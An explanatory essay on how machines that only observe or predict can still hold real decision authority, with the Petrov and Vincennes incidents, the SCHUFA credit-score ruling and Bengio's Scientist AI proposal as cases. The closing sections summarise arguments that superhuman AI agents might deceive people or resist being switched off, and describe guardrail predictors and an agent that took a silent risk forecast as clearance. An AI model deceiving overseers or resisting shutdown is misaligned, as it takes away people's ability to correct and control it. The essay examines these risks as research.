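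In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out what several possible projects are worth. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth B. If only he succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If neither succeeds, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect:

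E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose a doctor finds out for herself what is wrong with 20 per cent of her patients, and a monitor provides enough information to decide 90 per cent of cases. A decision based on her own findings has benefit B, and one based on the monitor has benefit 0.8B. Information from the monitor then determines the decision in 72 per cent of cases, and her own findings determine it in 20 per cent. Her expected benefit per patient is 0.78B, compared with 0.20B if she ignored the monitor. She is right to rely on it, even though she controls only a fifth of the decisions.

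A monitor has no interests, so α has to stand for how well its makers' choices suit the doctor's patients. In the model, an employee whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to look for good projects, which is one of the main arguments for letting him decide. That argument doesn't apply to a monitor, which collects the same readings however often the doctor overrules it, so checking it takes only her time. But she is often short of time, and Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate.

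Aghion and Tirole's model offers some support for machines that observe. They call information hard if the boss can verify it once she has it, and soft if she can treat it only as a suggestion. A blood pressure that the doctor can check against the trace is fairly hard, and a bare recommendation is soft. However, the subordinate in the model chooses which of his findings to report, and the boss learns nothing about the ones he left out by verifying the ones he reported.

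A filter can settle a decision without recommending anything. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and three patients who might need it. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.

| Patient | Upper blood pressure now | Fall in the past hour | Lactate (normal is below about 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed 4 | 98 | 42 | 1.9 |
| Bed 9 | 82 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Bed 15 | 106 | 6 | 5.2 |

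The doctor has one minute to choose a patient for the available bed, and her screen has room for one column. She will probably choose the patient in bed 9 if it shows current blood pressure, the patient in bed 4 if it shows the fall in pressure, and the patient in bed 15 if it shows lactate. All the figures are correct and she chooses freely, but whoever selected the column has in effect decided which patient gets the bed. With all three columns and a few more minutes, she might notice that the patient in bed 9 has low but steady pressure and normal lactate, and may not need the available bed.

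Choosing which column of data to show is a hidden judgment, much like setting a threshold, but it is harder to notice. Nurses who get too many false alarms will complain about the threshold, but a doctor who has never seen the lactate result has nothing to alert them that it was left out.

### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches, when it reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov later told the BBC that a siren howled while he sat looking at a large red screen with the word "launch" on it, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017). He correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Akarinohon's *Stanislav Petrov* attributes it to sunlight on high clouds over North Dakota, in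 a rare alignment with the satellites' orbits.

Oko interpreted the light its satellites detected as a launch. Petrov overruled that interpretation mainly because he expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing. Akarinohon adds that the warning had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast.

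Petrov's main reason fits Bayes' rule. Suppose a fault in the system was ten times as likely that night as an American attack, and a fault was fifty times as likely as an attack to produce a report of just five missiles. The odds against an attack would then have been 500 to 1. Petrov had no such figures, but he knew something about American strategy that the system did not take into account. The radar was also a separate instrument, which sunlight on clouds could not fool in the same way. Few users of decision-support systems have such good independent grounds for doubting the system.

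He had no formal authority to retaliate or to hold back. His job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant. They knew less about it than he did, so they had good reason to accept his report, which gave him a good deal of real authority. But the machine could also alert them without him. According to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a warning of five missiles automatically triggered an alert to the general staff before he had decided whether the attack was real. Whether a person stays in charge therefore depends partly on who else receives the machine's output.

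People remember the case because it ended well. Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and in a real attack the same reasoning would have misled his superiors. Less than four weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were extremely tense. Another officer might have taken that as a reason to believe the warning.

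### The airliner that was climbing

The crew of the USS Vincennes had better observations than Petrov but reached the wrong conclusion. On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, climbed steadily and sent a civilian identification code throughout, according to recorded data described in Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The crew of another American ship, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, killing all 290 people on the plane.

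The display that left the crew to work out changes in altitude themselves was only part of the problem. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that an operator picked up a military identification signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and matched it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence also received the airliner's civilian signal, but he knew that Iranian military aircraft sent both kinds. As a sensible independent check, he had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

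Captain Will Rogers then asked what aircraft number 4474 was doing, and the crew told him it was descending. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, this was true, but 4474 no longer referred to the airliner. The Sides had been tracking the airliner as number 4131, and the computer had adopted that number for it and given 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines this mix-up as one possible explanation for the crew's belief that the airliner was descending.

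Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the navy's investigation blamed the operators for misreading the radar data under the pressure of combat. If the account of the track numbers is right, the machine was also partly at fault. It had measured the height of both aircraft correctly, but an observation also has to make clear which object it describes. Rogers seems not to have known that the track number had changed, so he applied a correct report about one aircraft to the other.

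Rogers made the final choice, but he depended on what his crew told him, so much of the authority lay with the people reading the screens. He also had very little time, because the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). So Rogers set a very low threshold for shooting, since he wanted proof that the plane was harmless before he would hold fire.

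The case is evidence against the idea that correct observations are enough. A display that interpreted the track, with a message such as "climbing, civilian code, probably an airliner", might have made the crew reconsider. It might also have repeated their mistake if the software had accepted the military signal that the operator had matched to the plane.

Petrov and Rogers both used context. Petrov had a specific idea of what an attack would look like, and the warning didn't fit it. Rogers's crew on the Vincennes expected an attack, and the identification signal, the schedule and the report of a descent all seemed to confirm one. Each check had failed for a different reason, but together they must have looked like strong evidence.

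### When a credit score counts as a decision

European courts have had to decide whether a company that supplies only information can be responsible for the decision that follows. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

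The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused loans to people with poor scores. The Court of Justice looked at who had real authority over the decision, even though the lender had the formal authority to make it.

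The court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation the lender didn't have, and SCHUFA, which had one, would not have to give it.

A credit score is an interpretation, so the judgment doesn't directly cover a machine that only lists late payments. But its reasoning could extend to such a machine if lenders refused nearly everyone on the list. The reasoning has two difficulties. The same score can count as a decision at one bank and as mere information at another, depending on how each bank uses it. Heavy reliance also does not prove that the person has given up control, since a loan officer might examine every application carefully and still agree with the score 98 per cent of the time because the score is good.

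### Safeguards

Giving people access to the raw data is the most obvious safeguard. Naval officers asked for it when they evaluated displays for deciding whether to engage a target. It also lets a doctor check whether the monitor has reported a reading correctly. The evidence that people use it well is weaker. The crew of the Vincennes had such access, and so did the students in the life-support experiment who were misled by a wrong diagnosis. Raw data also come from the machine's sensors, so they can't reveal what no sensor measures, such as weakness in a patient's legs.

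A machine can at least show what it has not examined. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes what can happen when it doesn't. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, was handling an appeal to restore a video. Before acting, it consulted software that forecasts the risk of a planned action. The software predicted zero risk and gave no details. The agent treated this as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead as planned. This is a single case involving a program, but a nurse could easily treat a silent monitor the same way. The screen should clearly distinguish "checked for bleeding, found no sign" from "did not check leg strength".

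There is little direct evidence on whether people would act on such reports. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with surveillance craft, where showing people the conditions that made a recommendation unreliable recovered part of the loss caused by bad advice.

Hospitals can also audit the cases that the machine did not flag, but this takes a lot of work. On the day-surgery ward described earlier, the monitor misses a bleed in about 1 of every 940 patients it doesn't flag. If the hospital examined 100 of these patients at random, it would have only about a 1 in 10 chance of finding a missed bleed. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, it would have to examine about 2,800.

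A hospital can look back at the patients who turned out to be bleeding and count how many the monitor had missed, which is much cheaper than auditing patients at random. The Swedish breast-screening trial similarly counted cancers that appeared between screenings. This method finds only the misses that later come to light, so a hospital might combine it with a small random audit.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, review the research for the American army's air defence units. They report that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour, and that making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can fill it in without thinking. Regular practice without the aid is meant to preserve skill, and Hawley and his colleagues recommend regular simulator sessions for this purpose. But a simulator can't reproduce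 faults that nobody has foreseen, and operators' skill matters most when those faults occur.

Handing some of the work back to people during normal operation may also help. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which shifting tasks between person and machine as needed worked better than a fixed division. But regular unaided work does not seem to have protected the Polish colonoscopy doctors' skill. Hawley and colleagues conclude that good supervision needs a skilled operator who interacts with the system meaningfully and fairly continuously. A machine that only observes leaves its user more to do than one that also decides. But none of these safeguards will help much if the hospital gives the doctor so many patients that she has no time to use them.

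### Machines that explain and predict but do not act

Some researchers want a similar division for AI systems far more capable than a bedside monitor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that AI agents with superhuman abilities might deceive people or resist being switched off in pursuit of their goals. They propose instead a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the system for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose.

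Explanations and predictions go well beyond observation because they are interpretations. If a doctor asks which of four treatments is most likely to save her patient, the answer is very nearly a recommendation. When the system serves as a guardrail, people may not decide individual cases at all. They only set the maximum acceptable risk of harm, and software blocks any action whose predicted risk exceeds it. *AI Safety* (2026) calls the predictor complementary to a wider system of safeguards, which would add independent verification and operational controls.

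Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, now develops the idea at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal version with two main features. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, just as training a weather model on old records doesn't reward it for getting people to carry umbrellas.

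They prove a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors that do equally well on the training objective, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof doesn't show that R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, which is unlikely to arise by accident. The argument for a small C is that training doesn't reward causing harm.

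LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. The case also leaves open whether people would stay in charge. They could come to depend on an honest predictor for nearly everything they knew about a decision, and the predictor would then have the real authority even without aims of its own. According to Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model can also control a decision without lying, by choosing what to report.

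In the 2026 design, software around the predictor can also hold back an answer that would be too dangerous to release. It then returns a "no prediction" mark, so the user at least knows that something is missing.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can influence events even if nobody intends it to. An election forecast, for example, may persuade some people not to vote. The 2025 proposal suggests asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. This removes any incentive to steer events, but the answer may be wrong in the real world, where people read it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of navigation apps, which only suggest routes but change the traffic because so many drivers follow them. If an app sends many drivers down a quiet street because it is the fastest route, that street may become the slowest.

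The 2026 version instead treats the release of a prediction as an event and also predicts its effects. This approach has a problem when more than one prediction could prove accurate if published. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail. If the system publishes a 5 per cent chance of failure, customers leave their money in the bank and it probably survives. If the system publishes 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw and the bank probably fails.

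Bengio and colleagues reply that the software around the predictor would choose between such predictions using explicit rules that people can audit. This is a good answer to the fear that the predictor has a hidden agenda, but it leaves whoever writes the rules to decide whether the bank survives, much as the person who picked the column decided who got the hospital bed.

### Competition from machines that act

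The other main objection is that people will prefer machines that act. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a person who has to approve everything eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If her approval takes up half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. She may also stop improving the results. In chess tournaments that allowed people to use computers, human judgment was valuable at first, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided who won.

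Systems that act may also learn better, because they can choose what data to collect. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that cannot experiment will often be unable to tell causes from correlations and will fall behind those that can. The 2025 proposal allows the system to design experiments, which people could carry out, but that would be slower. The same critic points out that the system might answer a question about how to cure cancer with a plan that includes building an AI agent. *Tools want to become agents* similarly argues that the most effective resource available to the person asking is often the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

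Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They wrote in 2025 that competition was already favoring more autonomous systems, and that someone could turn their predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. Bengio has since begun to design an agent of this kind, with safeguards. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said the system could estimate how likely each action was to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and that these estimates could determine its actions.

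Such an agent might well be safer than the ones companies now build, but people would choose only its goals and limits and would no longer make the final choice about each action. Leading companies have not adopted the approach. Bengio thinks they are too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different method, and Wiblin suggested that a company that moved a fifth of its staff to the idea would fall behind if the idea failed. Fortune (2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. Bengio therefore also calls for international agreements, because without them a company that slows down to keep people in control can lose its place to one that does not.
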